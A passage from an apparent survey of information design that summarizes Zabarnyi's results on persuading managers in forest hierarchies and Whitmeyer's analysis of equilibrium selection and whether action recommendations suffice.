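In many organizations, communication is partly private and partly public. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, studies a supplier who sends reports to managers. There are two states, and each manager decides whether to buy. The hierarchy is a forest, meaning that each manager has at most one direct supervisor, and supervisors see everything that the people below them see.

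In an example with two equally likely states, three managers each decide whether to buy from a supplier. Buying gives each manager a payoff of 1 in the good state. In the bad state, manager 1 loses 1 by buying and the other two lose 2 each. Manager 1 therefore buys if the probability of the good state is at least 1/2, and the others buy if it is at least 2/3. The supplier earns 1 if at least two managers buy.

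| Who sees what | Supplier's best payoff |
|---|---|
| Each manager sees only his own report | 1 |
| Manager 1 also sees the other two reports | 5/6 |
| Manager 1 sees all reports, and manager 2 sees manager 3's | 3/4 |
| Everyone sees the same report | 3/4 |

With private reports, manager 1 learns nothing and buys. In the bad state, the supplier recommends buying to just one of the other two, chosen at random. A supervisor who saw both reports would notice that they differ and know that the state is bad.

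Forests are easier to analyze than other hierarchies because of a result by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, which Zabarnyi uses throughout. In a forest, a single scheme can produce a given distribution of posteriors for each manager if every distribution averages to the prior and each supervisor's distribution is a mean-preserving spread of each direct subordinate's. The supplier can also restrict each manager's beliefs to 0, 1 and the managers' thresholds, just as a sender with one receiver can restrict herself to outer points.

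If the supplier's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each manager, only these separate distributions matter, and a small linear program finds the best scheme. Zabarnyi also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the payoff depends only on how many managers buy, although the scheme may use exponentially many signals.

A payoff is supermodular if an additional buyer is worth at least as much when more of the others buy. With private signals, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for such payoffs. Zabarnyi proves that with a hierarchy, the problem is NP-hard for them even if the managers form separate chains of three. A polynomial-time algorithm can still guarantee 1/(h + 1) of the optimum, where h is the number of supervisory levels above the lowest manager. For chains of three, that is one third. If the hierarchy is not a forest, the problem is NP-hard even when the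 payoff depends only on the number of buyers.

### Which equilibrium will the receivers play?

The program for several receivers assumes that they play the sender's preferred equilibrium, in which everyone obeys. With one receiver, this assumption matters only when he is indifferent, but with several, disobeying may also be an equilibrium, because each receiver may want to disobey if he expects the others to.

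Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, constructs a game in which this happens. Each of two agents has two actions, one of which is his target, but he does not know which. One agent, chosen at random, is the leader, who loses 1 if he misses his target, whatever the other agent does. The follower does best to hit his target if the leader hits his, and to miss if the leader misses. The designer earns 1 if both hit their targets and 0 if both miss.

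If she recommends the targets but does not reveal the roles, each agent thinks he is equally likely to lead or follow. On average he gets 0 if both hit or both miss, and −1 otherwise. Both agents obeying is an equilibrium, but so is both doing the opposite of what she recommends. If she also announces who leads, the leader obeys whatever the follower does, so the follower obeys too, and this is the only equilibrium. The announcement does not change what she recommends, so a scheme that only recommends actions leaves it out.

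Whitmeyer considers designers who judge a scheme by its whole set of equilibrium payoffs. He proves that recommendations are enough in every finite game if and only if the designer counts on her favorite equilibrium. If there is only one state, they are also enough for a designer who fears the worst equilibrium, because the receivers can ignore her signals and play any equilibrium of the game without them. The problem of equilibrium selection does not arise for the voters and managers in the examples above, because each one's best action depends only on his own belief about the state.
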